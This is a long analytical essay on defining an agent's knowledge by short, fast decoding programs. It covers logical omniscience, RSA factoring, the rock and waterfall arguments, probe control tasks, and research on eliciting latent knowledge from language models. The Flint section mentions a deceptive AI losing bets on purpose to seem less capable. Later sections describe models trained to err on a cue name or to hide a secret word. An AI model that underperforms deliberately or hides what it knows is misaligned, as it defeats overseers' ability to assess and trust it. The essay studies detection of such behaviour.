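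A commenter on Demski's post also objected that only a limited number of facts can be L-known for any given $L$. This is true of Hudson's version, as the earlier count of questions below a given score showed, but not when the decoder may abstain. With 1,024 possible states, a yes-or-no question corresponds to a list of 1,024 answers, so there are $2^{1024}$ different questions. A decoder that says "yes" in one state and abstains in all the others is correct for every question whose answer in that state is "yes". Half of the questions meet this condition, so a single program can establish knowledge of $2^{1023}$ facts.

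The commenter also worried that, for programs of realistic size, any limit high enough to be useful might be too high to exclude anything. This worry is more serious, and whether it comes true depends partly on the size of $W$. For a trace of $2^{40}$ bits, the program that recognises one state by a prime and a remainder has a total of roughly $2\log_2|W| + 180$. Suppose the direct translator for some predictor has a total of just under 5,000, so $L$ must be about 5,000 to include it. If $W$ has fewer than about $2^{2400}$ states, or $10^{722}$, the predictor knows every fact that its state settles.

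No training set comes near that size, but the number of possible situations might, since 400 objects with 100 possible positions each can be arranged in $10^{800}$ ways. A limit high enough to include a complicated translator can therefore exclude something only if decoders must also be correct in situations that nobody has observed.

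## Mathematical facts and logical consequences

A mathematical fact is the same in every situation, so adding situations to $W$ never removes knowledge of it. The number 83 is prime whether or not a thief has broken into the vault, so a program that ignores its input and outputs "yes" is always right about whether 83 is prime. If this program is 10 bits long and takes 4 steps, its total is $10 + \log_2 4 = 12$. At any limit above 12, every agent, including a brick, has L-knowledge that 83 is prime.

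The same program establishes knowledge of every other true mathematical statement, however hard it is to prove. Nobody has worked out whether White can force a win at chess, but one of the two constant answers is right, so every agent has L-knowledge of the answer. If all the situations in $W$ obey the same laws of physics, those laws are just as easy to know.

Decoders for the logical consequences of ordinary facts have only slightly higher totals than decoders for the facts themselves. In Soysal's example, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students but not that this number is prime. Suppose her memory has a record of the number, which could be anything up to 8,191 (13 binary digits). A decoder for "Does the school have 6,299 students?" contains the number 6,299 and compares it with the record. Its program is 73 bits long and runs in 16 steps, so its total is 77 (73 + log₂ 16). Someone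 who knows that 6,299 is prime can turn this into a decoder for "Is the number of students prime?" that answers "yes" if the record matches 6,299 and abstains otherwise. This decoder is never wrong, does no arithmetic, and is only a few bits longer. By Demski's definition, Ola therefore knows that the number is prime.

The same change works whenever $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ in every situation in $W$. A decoder for $\psi$ can output "yes" whenever the decoder for $\varphi$ does, and abstain otherwise. The extra program length and running time are the same whether the proof that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ takes one line or a thousand pages, because the program never carries out the proof. L-knowledge of single facts is therefore still subject to logical omniscience.

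### The factors of RSA-2048

Hudson's examples of work that nobody could finish include factoring RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. It is the product of two primes, each with about 1,024 binary digits, and numbers of this size protect much encrypted traffic. According to the status page *Is RSA broken?* (2026), nobody had broken RSA-2048 by 1 December 2026. The page estimates that factoring it would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896, the current record.

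Yet there is a short, fast program that prints the factors. Suppose the agent's state contains RSA-2048 itself. The program stores one of the primes, divides RSA-2048 by it and prints both. The prime takes 1,024 bits and the instructions perhaps another 100. Long division takes about $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 = 2^{20}$ steps, or about a thousandth of a second. The total is

$$1{,}024 + 100 + 20 = 1{,}144.$$

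L-knowledge requires only that this program exist, so at a limit of 1,200, every agent with the number in memory knows its factors. This holds even though nobody can write the program today, since the prime it must contain is unknown.

The definition also fails to capture when a fact is discovered. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896 using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. A program that stores one of the number's primes, which is about 448 bits long, has a total of about 566. The total was the same before September 2026, so at a limit of 600, anyone with a copy of the number would have known its factors even then.

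A lower limit helps with this question. At a limit of 300, a machine that has only the number may not know the factors, while a machine that has stored them needs only a short program to copy them out. But a lower limit does not help with yes-or-no questions about the same primes. For example, a program that always prints the correct answer to "Is the fifth binary digit of the smaller prime a 1?" has a total of only 12. The machine can therefore know each digit of the prime separately without knowing the prime.

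### Making the question part of the input

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a smaller case of the same puzzle, taken from Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1{,}591$, for instance by computing $40^2 - 3^2$. The same people might struggle to name the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether these people know the factors.

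Aaronson answers that knowing whether single statements are true is only a small part of what we mean by knowledge. When we ask whether someone knows Spanish, or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether they have a method that answers a large set of questions in a reasonable time. The two questions about 1,591 belong to different sets. One set contains questions about whether given numbers have a given product, and long multiplication settles all of these quickly. The other contains questions about the factors of a given number, and nobody knows a method for answering these on ordinary computers that stays fast as the numbers grow.

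He applies the same idea to $2^{43112609}-1$, which was the largest known prime in 2011. The phrase "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609}-1$" also specifies exactly one prime, yet nobody would say that prime is known. The difference is that a fast method exists for writing out the digits of $2^k-1$ for any $k$, while no known method provably finds the next prime nearly as fast.

To use this idea in L-knowledge, one can make the question part of the decoder's input, as it is for a knowledge algorithm. Let $Q$ be a family of questions, and let $X_q(w)$ be the true answer to question $q$ in situation $w$. A decoder $p$ now receives both a state and a question. It is correct for the family if

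$$\text{for every } w' \in W \text{ and } q' \in Q:\quad a_p(s(w'),q') = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; b_p(s(w'),q') = X_{q'}(w').$$

A program that always says "yes" fails on a family of questions if any of them has the answer "no". In the family "Is $n$ prime?", it is right about 83 but wrong about 84.

This change does not exclude a decoder that stores a prime factor of RSA-2048, because the decoder may still abstain. It can test whether its prime divides the number in the question, print the factors if it does, and abstain otherwise. It is never wrong, so everyone still knows the factors of RSA-2048 at a limit of 1,200. To exclude this decoder, the definition must also require the program to answer every question in the family, just as Hudson requires an answer in every state.

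| Question | Method | Length in bits | Log₂ of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the product of any two 1,024-bit numbers? | long multiplication | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| What are the factors of RSA-2048? | stores one prime | 1,124 | 20 | 1,144 |
| What are the factors of any product of two 1,024-bit primes? | tries every possible divisor | 100 | 1,044 | 1,144 |

No program could store all the primes it would need for the last question, since there are more than $2^{1000}$ of that size. It can instead try every divisor, which takes up to $2^{1024}$ divisions. The total is the same as for RSA-2048 alone, so, as with the encrypted book, only a separate limit on running time distinguishes the two cases. Under the earlier limit of $2^{40}$ steps, a program that stores the prime can factor RSA-2048, but no known program can factor every number in the family. A program can multiply any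 pair of numbers well within the limit.

The choice of family also matters, as Aaronson acknowledges. Most people find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but easy if the number ends in 0, as 432,150 does. Aaronson suggests that someone knows the answer if they have a fast method for some wider type of question and also recognise that this question is of that type. A decoder that may abstain can meet both conditions by answering "composite" if the last digit is 0 and abstaining otherwise. But "numbers divisible by this particular 1,024-bit prime" is also a type of number, and the definition provides no way to exclude it as artificial. Allowing abstention therefore also admits a decoder that simply stores the prime. If abstention is forbidden, a person who notices the final 0 doesn't know the answer unless they can handle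 every other number too.

Another objection is that using families of questions makes agents omniscient about methods instead of facts. If a short, fast factoring program exists, every agent counts as knowing how to factor even before anyone discovers the program. Aaronson replies that an agent may be able to compute something without knowing a suitable algorithm, or without knowing what its algorithm computes. That would require a further account of how agents know algorithms. He still considers the change progress because some ignorance can be explained without such an account. For example, people may be unable to factor large numbers simply because no fast method exists.

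Like the cryptographers' polynomial limit, Aaronson's version does not settle questions of a fixed size, such as how to play chess on an ordinary board. Playing perfectly would take perhaps $10^{60}$ steps, which is technically a constant. But $10^{60}$ is about $2^{199}$, far more than the $2^{40}$ steps allowed under L-knowledge with a separate time limit.

### The laws of epistemic logic

Possible-worlds knowledge obeys all the laws in the table below, most of which Halpern and Pucella list as standard. To compare them with L-knowledge of single facts, let $\mathrm{Know}_L(\varphi)$ mean that some correct decoder with a total below $L$ answers "yes" to $\varphi$ in the actual situation.

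| Law | Meaning | Budget it needs under L-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whatever the agent knows is true. | no addition |
| Generalisation | The agent knows every theorem. | about 12 |
| Conjunction | An agent that knows two facts knows that both hold. | up to roughly the sum of the two budgets |
| Modus ponens | An agent that knows $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$, then $\psi$" knows $\psi$. | up to roughly the sum of the two budgets |
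| Positive introspection | An agent that knows something knows that it knows it. | a small addition |
| Negative introspection | An agent that does not know something knows that it does not. | no small addition is always enough |

The law of truth holds, as the definition already ensured, so no agent can have L-knowledge of a contradiction.

For conjunction, suppose that two facts each have a decoder with $K = 20$ and $T = 2^{10}$. Each total is 30, so the agent knows both facts at a limit of 31. The obvious way to establish that both hold is to run one decoder after the other, answer "yes" if both do, and abstain otherwise. This program contains both decoders and takes $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2^{11}$ steps. If the instructions that join them take $c$ bits, its total is

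$$20 + 20 + c + \log_2 2^{11} = 51 + c.$$

Alternating between the two decoders adds only one to the logarithm of the running time, so nearly all the increase comes from the program's length. Sharing common instructions may lower the total. But if each decoder consists mainly of the address of one entry in a large memory whose contents could be anything, then for most pairs of entries the combined program must contain both addresses, and the total cannot be brought close to 30.

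A decoder for "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" can be converted into one for $\varphi$ with little added program length or running time. The new decoder can output "yes" whenever the original does. It must abstain when the original outputs "no", since $\varphi$ may be true when the conjunction is false.

Modus ponens works like conjunction. Given a decoder for $\varphi$ and one for "if $\varphi$, then $\psi$", a program can run both and output "yes" for $\psi$ when both output "yes". It is never wrong, because $\psi$ is true whenever both premises are. With the same figures as before, the total is again $51 + c$. If the conditional is true throughout $W$, as a theorem is, its decoder only has to output "yes", and the total for $\psi$ is barely more than that for $\varphi$.

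Positive introspection relies on the decoder's first output bit. Suppose a correct decoder $p$ with a total below $L$ outputs "yes" for $\varphi$. A second program can run $p$ and output "the agent has L-knowledge of $\varphi$" whenever the first bit is true and the answer is "yes". In each such situation, $p$ is the decoder that the definition requires, provided it ran fast enough. The second program can ensure this with a clock that stops $p$ after $2^{L-\ell(p)}$ steps. The clock needs a few instructions and about $\log_2 L$ bits to store the time limit, or about 7 bits when $L$ is near 100.

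This result bears on Demski's level 1, which requires the predictor to know that it has accessible knowledge. The natural formula for this, L-knowledge of one's own L-knowledge, would add almost nothing to level 2. The person who believes in water demons would satisfy it, because a short program can report that the chemistry is accessible even though the person is unaware of this.

Negative introspection is more controversial. Aaronson notes that it leaves no room for "unknown unknowns". L-knowledge can satisfy it with a short program when the information is plainly missing. If the vault's record of the diamond's position is empty, no decoder can recover the position, but the program can detect the empty record and output that the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is.

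The law fails when the information is present but hard to extract. A program may output "not known" only in situations where no correct decoder with a total below $L$ outputs "yes". When $L = 150$, there may be almost $2^{150}$ programs to rule out. Running them all on the actual state is not enough, because some will output "yes" without being correct, and correctness depends on a program's outputs in every other situation in $W$ too. The program could instead recognise the actual state and output a stored "not known", but for some states this requires a total far above $L$.

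### Should knowledge survive every easy step?

An agent can realistically know each of several facts without knowing their conjunction. If an agent stores a thousand unrelated facts, each with a decoder like the two above, the obvious program for establishing all of them together needs 20,000 bits of decoders and about $2^{20}$ steps, for a total of about 20,020. With a limit of 31, the agent can look up any one of the facts but not all of them. If knowledge at that limit were closed under conjunction, the agent would count as knowing the whole list, even though it could not read the whole list within the limit.

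However, it seems odd to say that somebody knows two facts but not that both are true. Soysal argues that people already know what is a trivial step away, which counts against a definition that excludes such steps. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes solving logical omniscience as finding the right balance between idealising agents and respecting their logical abilities. With L-knowledge of single facts, an agent can know two facts but not their conjunction, yet know a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove. This reverses the right balance, because real agents usually notice the conjunction and miss the theorem. The failure of closure is therefore a merit when measuring how much must be read, but not when describing how people reason.

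One way to keep closure without omniscience is to measure effort only roughly. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed axioms for functions that are efficient to compute. They include addition and multiplication, let one function take another's output as its input, and allow a limited kind of repetition. Aaronson explains that these axioms yield exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time. An agent could therefore combine its methods as the axioms allow without becoming able to compute everything. This works only because two polynomial-time programs run in succession still take polynomial time, a property that no fixed limit such as 31 has. Aaronson regards Cobham's axioms as a solution for the limiting case in which questions grow without bound, and thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the general problem.

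For a particular agent, a better compromise is to state the budget in each claim and let it grow with each step. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) develops logics of this kind. If budget $a$ is enough for one piece of evidence and budget $b$ for another, then $a$ and $b$ together are enough for both. How budgets combine depends on the resource. A robot that explores one route and then another needs a budget equal to the sum of the distances. An observer who needs the first five symbols of a signal for one conclusion and the first eight for another needs only the first eight for both.

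For L-knowledge, the budget could be a pair consisting of length and time, and modus ponens would become

$$\mathrm{Know}_{\ell_1,\,T_1}(\varphi) \text{ and } \mathrm{Know}_{\ell_2,\,T_2}(\varphi \to \psi) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Know}_{\ell_1+\ell_2+c,\;T_1+T_2+d}(\psi),$$

where $c$ and $d$ are the few bits and steps needed to combine the answers. An agent then never loses a conclusion. The conclusion only becomes more expensive, and the reader of the claim can decide whether the price is acceptable.

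Grading the budget does not by itself make harder reasoning require a larger budget. Majer and colleagues deliberately do not assume that logical truths can be known without resources, since hard proofs take resources. But under another of their rules, a budget that is enough for some evidence is also enough for everything the evidence implies. All logical truths hold in the same worlds, so an easy one and a hard one require the same budget.

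Requiring a program to answer in every case makes it do the reasoning, so its total includes the time the reasoning takes. Suppose a program must copy out the number of students from Ola's memory, whatever the number is. With 60 bits of instructions and 16 steps, its total is $60 + \log_2 16 = 64$. If it must instead say whether the number is prime, for any number up to 8,191, it cannot rely on recognising 6,299. It can try every divisor up to 90, which takes about $2^{14}$ steps. With 90 bits of instructions, its total is $90 + 14 = 104$. Unless there is a test with a much lower total, at a limit of 80 Ola knows how many students there are but not whether the number is prime, and at a limit of 110 she knows both.

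## Whether the knowledge is the agent's or the decoder's

A decoder that stores a prime factor of RSA-2048 supplies nearly everything needed to factor it, since the agent's state contributes only the number to divide. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about an extreme version of this problem. A complicated enough decoder could read any knowledge into a rock or a waterfall. If such readings count, knowledge defined by decoders has little to do with the agent.

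### Rocks and waterfalls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) pairs this with a similar claim by John Searle. A finite automaton is a machine that moves among a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose one goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the first and third "A" and the other two "B", the rock goes through the same sequence. Putnam used this argument against the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind, since by the same argument a rock runs that program too.

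*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes an argument about a waterfall. The laws of physics turn $n$ possible initial states of the waterfall into $n$ different final states. Given any rule that reorders the numbers from 1 to $n$, one can number the initial states from 1 to $n$ and label each final state with the number the rule produces from its initial state's number. The waterfall then seems to carry out the rule, which might encode a chess-playing program. Searle concluded that waterfalls show "intelligent behavior" in the same sense as thermostats and pocket calculators, and that this sense has no relevance to psychology.

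David Chalmers replied in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996) that implementing an automaton constrains a system much more than Putnam allowed. The automaton's rules must also hold for states the system could have entered but didn't, whereas the rock's labels cover only the four states that occurred. Demski's requirement that a decoder be correct in other situations has a similar effect. That requirement isn't enough by itself, because a long enough decoder could contain a label for every state in $W$.

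Aaronson replies to the waterfall argument by considering the work of labelling the waterfall's states. To play chess with the waterfall's help, someone would need a fast program that turns a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and a good move would have to be easy to read from the final state. Since water has no connection with chess, such a program would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall can be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and uses similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall's "meaning" in a sense has nothing to do with chess, whoever is looking at it.

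The comparison is informative only if the translating program is too weak to solve the problem alone. Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. A problem in P is hardest if a program given instant answers to it could solve every other problem in P. If the program can run for polynomial time, every problem in P meets this definition, because the program can ignore the answers and do the work itself. Theorists therefore commonly limit the program to about $\log n$ bits of working memory for an input of length $n$, which is roughly 20 bits when $n$ is a million.

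The way a problem is written down can also contain its answer. Aaronson notes that factoring would be trivial if whole numbers always came as lists of their prime factors. L-knowledge has the same weakness, so one has to fix how an agent's state is encoded as a string of bits before choosing the questions.

A time limit alone would not rule out a decoder that is one huge lookup table. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, compare such tables with the multiplication tables that children memorise. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 recalls 7 × 8 and works out the rest, but a child who had memorised every product of numbers up to three digits would only have to recall the answer. That table would have about a million entries of up to 20 bits each, or about 20 million bits at most, while a program for long multiplication needs perhaps 100 bits. L-knowledge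 penalises program length, so the size of such a table counts against the decoder.

### Information that nobody can get at

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a definition of knowledge for physical systems with no obvious "agent" inside them. Flint wanted to be able to tell, for example, if a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, and might then switch it off. Asking the robot would not be a reliable test, and neither would offering it bets, since a deceptive AI might lose money on purpose to seem less capable. Flint would therefore have to examine the robot's internals.

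Flint considered four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

| A region gains knowledge when ... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| it comes to resemble its surroundings | a map stored in a computer as zeros and ones |
| its mutual information with its surroundings grows | a rock on which light leaves traces of human affairs |
| its digital states gain mutual information with the surroundings | a video camera that records all day and so "knows" more than a person |
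| its actions become better tuned to the surroundings | an accurate map of a coast, lost with the ship before anybody used it |

The rock is the most damaging counterexample to defining knowledge as mutual information, which measures how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Light that bounces off people and then strikes a rock alters individual electrons in it. Somebody with unlimited skill and patience could in principle work backwards from those electrons to what the people were doing. Under the mutual information definition, all of this counts as the rock's knowledge, because the definition ignores the difficulty of working backwards. The fourth definition avoids this problem, but like other use-based accounts, it excludes knowledge that happens to go unused.

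One commenter on Flint's post wanted to keep mutual information and accept that the rock knows a great deal. Flint answered that a robot with videos of people is much less worrying than one with a working model of them, even if the videos contain all the data for building the model. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested looking for the least complex way of interpreting a system as representing given facts. Chloe Thompson made this more exact with the formula

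$$K(x) - K(x|r),$$

where $x$ is the fact and $r$ is the state of the region. It gives the number of bits that a program for printing $x$ saves by having $r$ as input. Thompson soon had doubts about the formula, because it measures program length but not running time. It also credits a map with knowledge if somebody draws a dot on it at random and the dot happens to be in the right place.

Demski proposed L-knowledge ten months later. It avoids both problems because it penalizes running time and requires the decoder to be right in other situations. But it has no counterpart to Thompson's subtraction, so it cannot separate the state's contribution from the decoder's.

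### The same decoder without the state

One can restore the subtraction by asking how well a decoder could do without the agent. Suppose a coin toss decides, on each of 1,000 nights, whether the diamond is in the vault. The predictor records the position every night, and a decoder with a total of 60 reads the record. If the predictor's state is replaced with a number from 1 to 1,000 that only identifies the night, the program has to store the answers itself to be correct on every night. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists of answers but fewer than $2^{980}$ programs shorter than 980 bits, so the chance that any program that short works is less than one in a million. A plain table works with a total of about 1,060, made up of 1,000 bits of answers, 50 bits of instructions and 10 for the running time of about $2^{10}$ steps.

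A rock outside the vault is also in a different physical state each night, but that state is unrelated to the diamond. It can serve only as a label for the night, and the same counting argument applies.

| Question and machine | Total with the state | Total with only the night's number | Saving due to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? (predictor) | at most 60 | at least 980 | at least 920 |
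| Is the diamond in the vault? (rock) | at least 980 | at most 1,060 | at most 80 |
| Is 83 prime? (either) | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The baseline also removes the knowledge of mathematics that L-knowledge attributes to every brick. A program that always answers "yes" has the same total with or without the brick, so its answers don't count as the brick's knowledge.

This works only if the programs cannot abstain. Otherwise, a program could answer only on night 417. Ten bits are enough to pick out that night, so the program's total might well be below 60. The predictor would then get no credit for a position it had plainly recorded.

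The baseline program could also receive the predictor's inputs, which are the camera images and the planned actions. The saving then measures what the predictor's computation adds to its data. There is a limit to this credit. If the predictor's program $A$ has length $\ell(A)$ and takes $T_A$ steps, the baseline program can contain a copy of it, run the copy and then apply the decoder $p$. Apart from a few joining instructions, its total is

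$$\ell(p) + \ell(A) + \log(T_A + T_p).$$

An agent can therefore save a decoder at most about its own length plus the logarithm of its own running time. A 100-bit agent that runs for $2^{40}$ steps can save at most about 140 bits.

### Probes and their controls

Researchers who study neural networks had the same dispute about small trained decoders called probes. A probe takes a network's activations (the intermediate values it computes) and predicts a property of the input. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If a probe correctly labels the nouns and verbs in a sentence, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training examples.

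John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether the knowledge is the network's or the probe's. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have represented labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word gets which. Hewitt and Liang defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe with high accuracy on both tasks has low selectivity. Because it can memorise labels itself, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the network represents.

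In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. One of their methods sends the labels in blocks, training a new probe on all the blocks sent so far before sending the next. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and later blocks need few bits. The message length therefore reflects the effort of finding a good probe, which final accuracy does not measure.

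In the same year, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined information relative to a limited class of decoders in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let $V$ be the decoders that an observer can use. The usable information that a state $S$ gives about $X$ is

$$I_V(S \to X) = H_V(X) - H_V(X|S).$$

Here $H_V(X|S)$ is the average number of bits that the best decoder in $V$ still needs to specify $X$ after seeing $S$, and $H_V(X)$ is the average when the decoder gets a blank input in place of $S$. If $V$ contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of the nights and a machine holds an encrypted record of this. The mutual information is one bit a night. If nothing in $V$ can break the cipher, the usable information is zero, and it rises to one bit a night when somebody decrypts the record. Processing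 the record alone can never increase its mutual information with the diamond, but it can increase the usable information. Usable information therefore depends on what an agent has computed as well as on the data it has received, and Flint found this computation missing in the rock.

### Models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes recover the truth when a model's output is wrong. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so they should accept 12 + 34 = 56 and reject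 12 + 34 = 46.

In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They point out that a probe that follows the correct answer fits this training as well as one that follows whatever the model is about to output. The first corresponds to the direct translator in the vault example, and the second to a reporter that repeats misleading appearances. The two probes give different answers only on Bob's prompts.

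Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output, so the researchers chose the earliest layer whose score on the training distribution was nearly as good as the best layer's. This rule needs no answers to Bob's questions.

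Two of the methods bear directly on whether the knowledge comes from the probe. They look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, and they use people's labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". That decision conveys only one bit, so the labels cannot have supplied the answers. Trained on Alice's easy questions, both methods still recovered 54% of the gap on average. But out of ten million probes with random weights, a fair number also separated true from false reasonably well once labels had determined which end meant "true", so a moderately good score is weak evidence of any special representation of truth.

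The design also makes the task easier than the one in the vault. The researchers trained each network on the correct answers and the errors together, so training favored keeping both available. A network that learned to mislead people in some other way might not keep the truth in such an accessible form.

### Facts that a language model encodes but does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in ordinary language models that nobody had trained to err. They define knowledge relative to a scoring function $S$, which uses the model to score how likely an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is to be correct. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer. The model's knowledge for that question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

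$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to words in its output, while an internal one may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a clearly higher average than every external function.

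One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The six candidate answers gave eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was correct got five pairs right, and a linear probe on its activations got all eight.

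The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat all three external functions for every model and type of question. Its average score was higher than the best external function's by 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, or about 40% overall. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%. On 9% of the questions in the full study, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

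Gekhman and colleagues took care to keep the knowledge out of the probe. They removed overlaps between the people and things in the training and test questions. They also ran the baseline without the state, training classifiers on the text of the questions and answers instead of the activations. These classifiers scored between 95.6% and 99.9% on the training examples but between 49.1% and 50.9% on new questions, where guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 64.0%. The extra 14 points must come from something the network computes that is not readily available from the text alone.

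The extra information may not always be knowledge of the fact. The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's own first choices, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely, so a probe could partly learn to tell typical answers from odd ones. The text-only baselines are evidence against the simplest versions of this explanation, but activations may contain information about oddness that word counts miss.

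The true gap could be larger or smaller than the one measured. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because a better internal function might find more knowledge. But their definition compares the internal function with every possible external one, and they tried only three. A better way of asking the model could narrow the gap. The results for Llama suggest this, since asking the model whether an answer was correct revealed most of the knowledge that the probe found. The definition also doesn't limit the length or running time of either function. The output probabilities for enough different prompts might in principle determine the network's weights, and a program that reconstructed the network from them would count as external. Without some limit like the one in L-knowledge, it could therefore turn out that no knowledge counts as hidden.

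Other methods take more of the decoder from the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. One method that recovered it, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to activations from an earlier layer. The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it cannot have learned the secret separately. Methods that only questioned the model also worked, which suggests that this secret was not very deeply hidden.

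*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, whereas most earlier work trained an external decoder. It cites findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. Comparison across models is also a useful baseline, because an explainer that did equally well on another model's activations would depend less on the model it was explaining. But changing a model's weights is also a way of adding a decoder, and the added weights can store answers just as an external probe can. A fair test would train the same persona in a model that lacks the knowledge.

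### What a probe's success or failure proves

A decoder that is right on all the tested states gives an upper bound on an L-score, with $W$ limited to those states. Few probes are right on all of them, but one can raise a probe's threshold until the probe accepts no false statement in the test, and have it abstain below that threshold. The probe then meets Demski's definition for each true statement it still accepts.

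The bound is very weak. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights, which take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Instructions and running time bring the total to about 65,600. For a test with 1,000 states, a table could be shorter. By the method used earlier for books, some 36-bit prime gives each state a different remainder, and storing a 36-bit remainder and a one-bit answer for each state takes 37,000 bits. So at a limit of 65,600, the network has L-knowledge of every fact that its activations determine in the test, whether or not the probe works. The experiments are persuasive because nobody used the test answers to build the probe, but the definition doesn't require this.

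There is a link between program length and this kind of evidence. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, which Aaronson discusses for a different purpose, gives a number of labelled examples that is enough to trust a rule. If somebody finds a rule in a set $H$ that fits

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

random examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it will be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. Suppose we want at most 5% errors with 99% confidence. For decoders shorter than 400 bits, about 5,600 examples are enough. For decoders of 65,536 bits, the formula asks for about 909,000. (Testing on fresh examples is much cheaper, and a sharper version of the theorem asks for fewer in the case of linear probes.) A short decoder that fits many examples is thus unlikely to have fitted them by storing answers. Aaronson considers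 the phrase "from the same source" the theory's most serious drawback, and for the vault it excludes the faked videos that people most want to detect.

A failed probe proves even less, because it rules out only itself and perhaps other decoders of the same form. Suppose one activation, $a$, is 1 if the guard is asleep and 0 otherwise, and another, $b$, is 1 if the north camera is broken and 0 otherwise. The question is whether exactly one of these is true. A linear probe answers "yes" when $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is positive. To answer "yes" when exactly one activation is 1, it needs $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. To answer "no" when both are 0 or both are 1, it needs $c \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. No weights satisfy both conditions. A program of a few dozen bits could answer correctly by comparing the two activations.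 Allowing only linear probes excludes this program because of its form, but permits others a thousand times as long.

### The believer in water demons

Even a perfect decoder, tested against a fair baseline, may find something that the agent has no idea it knows. Demski's example is a person who believes in water demons. Suppose this person says that water boils because the demons flee the heat, and that an electric current turns water into two gases, one with twice the volume of the other, because every demon breaks into two parts of one kind and one of another. A decoder could translate "demon" as "molecule" and produce answers that a chemist would accept.

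The baseline shows which of those answers depend on the believer. "Water consists of molecules" is true in every situation, so a program can output it without access to the believer, who gets no credit for it. The amount of gas an experiment will produce varies, and a decoder has to calculate it unless it can read the believer's predictions. The decoder therefore supplies the chemical vocabulary but gets the predictions from the believer. The two-to-one ratio is harder to assign. The believer plainly has it in mind, but gets no credit for it under the baseline because it too is the same in every situation.

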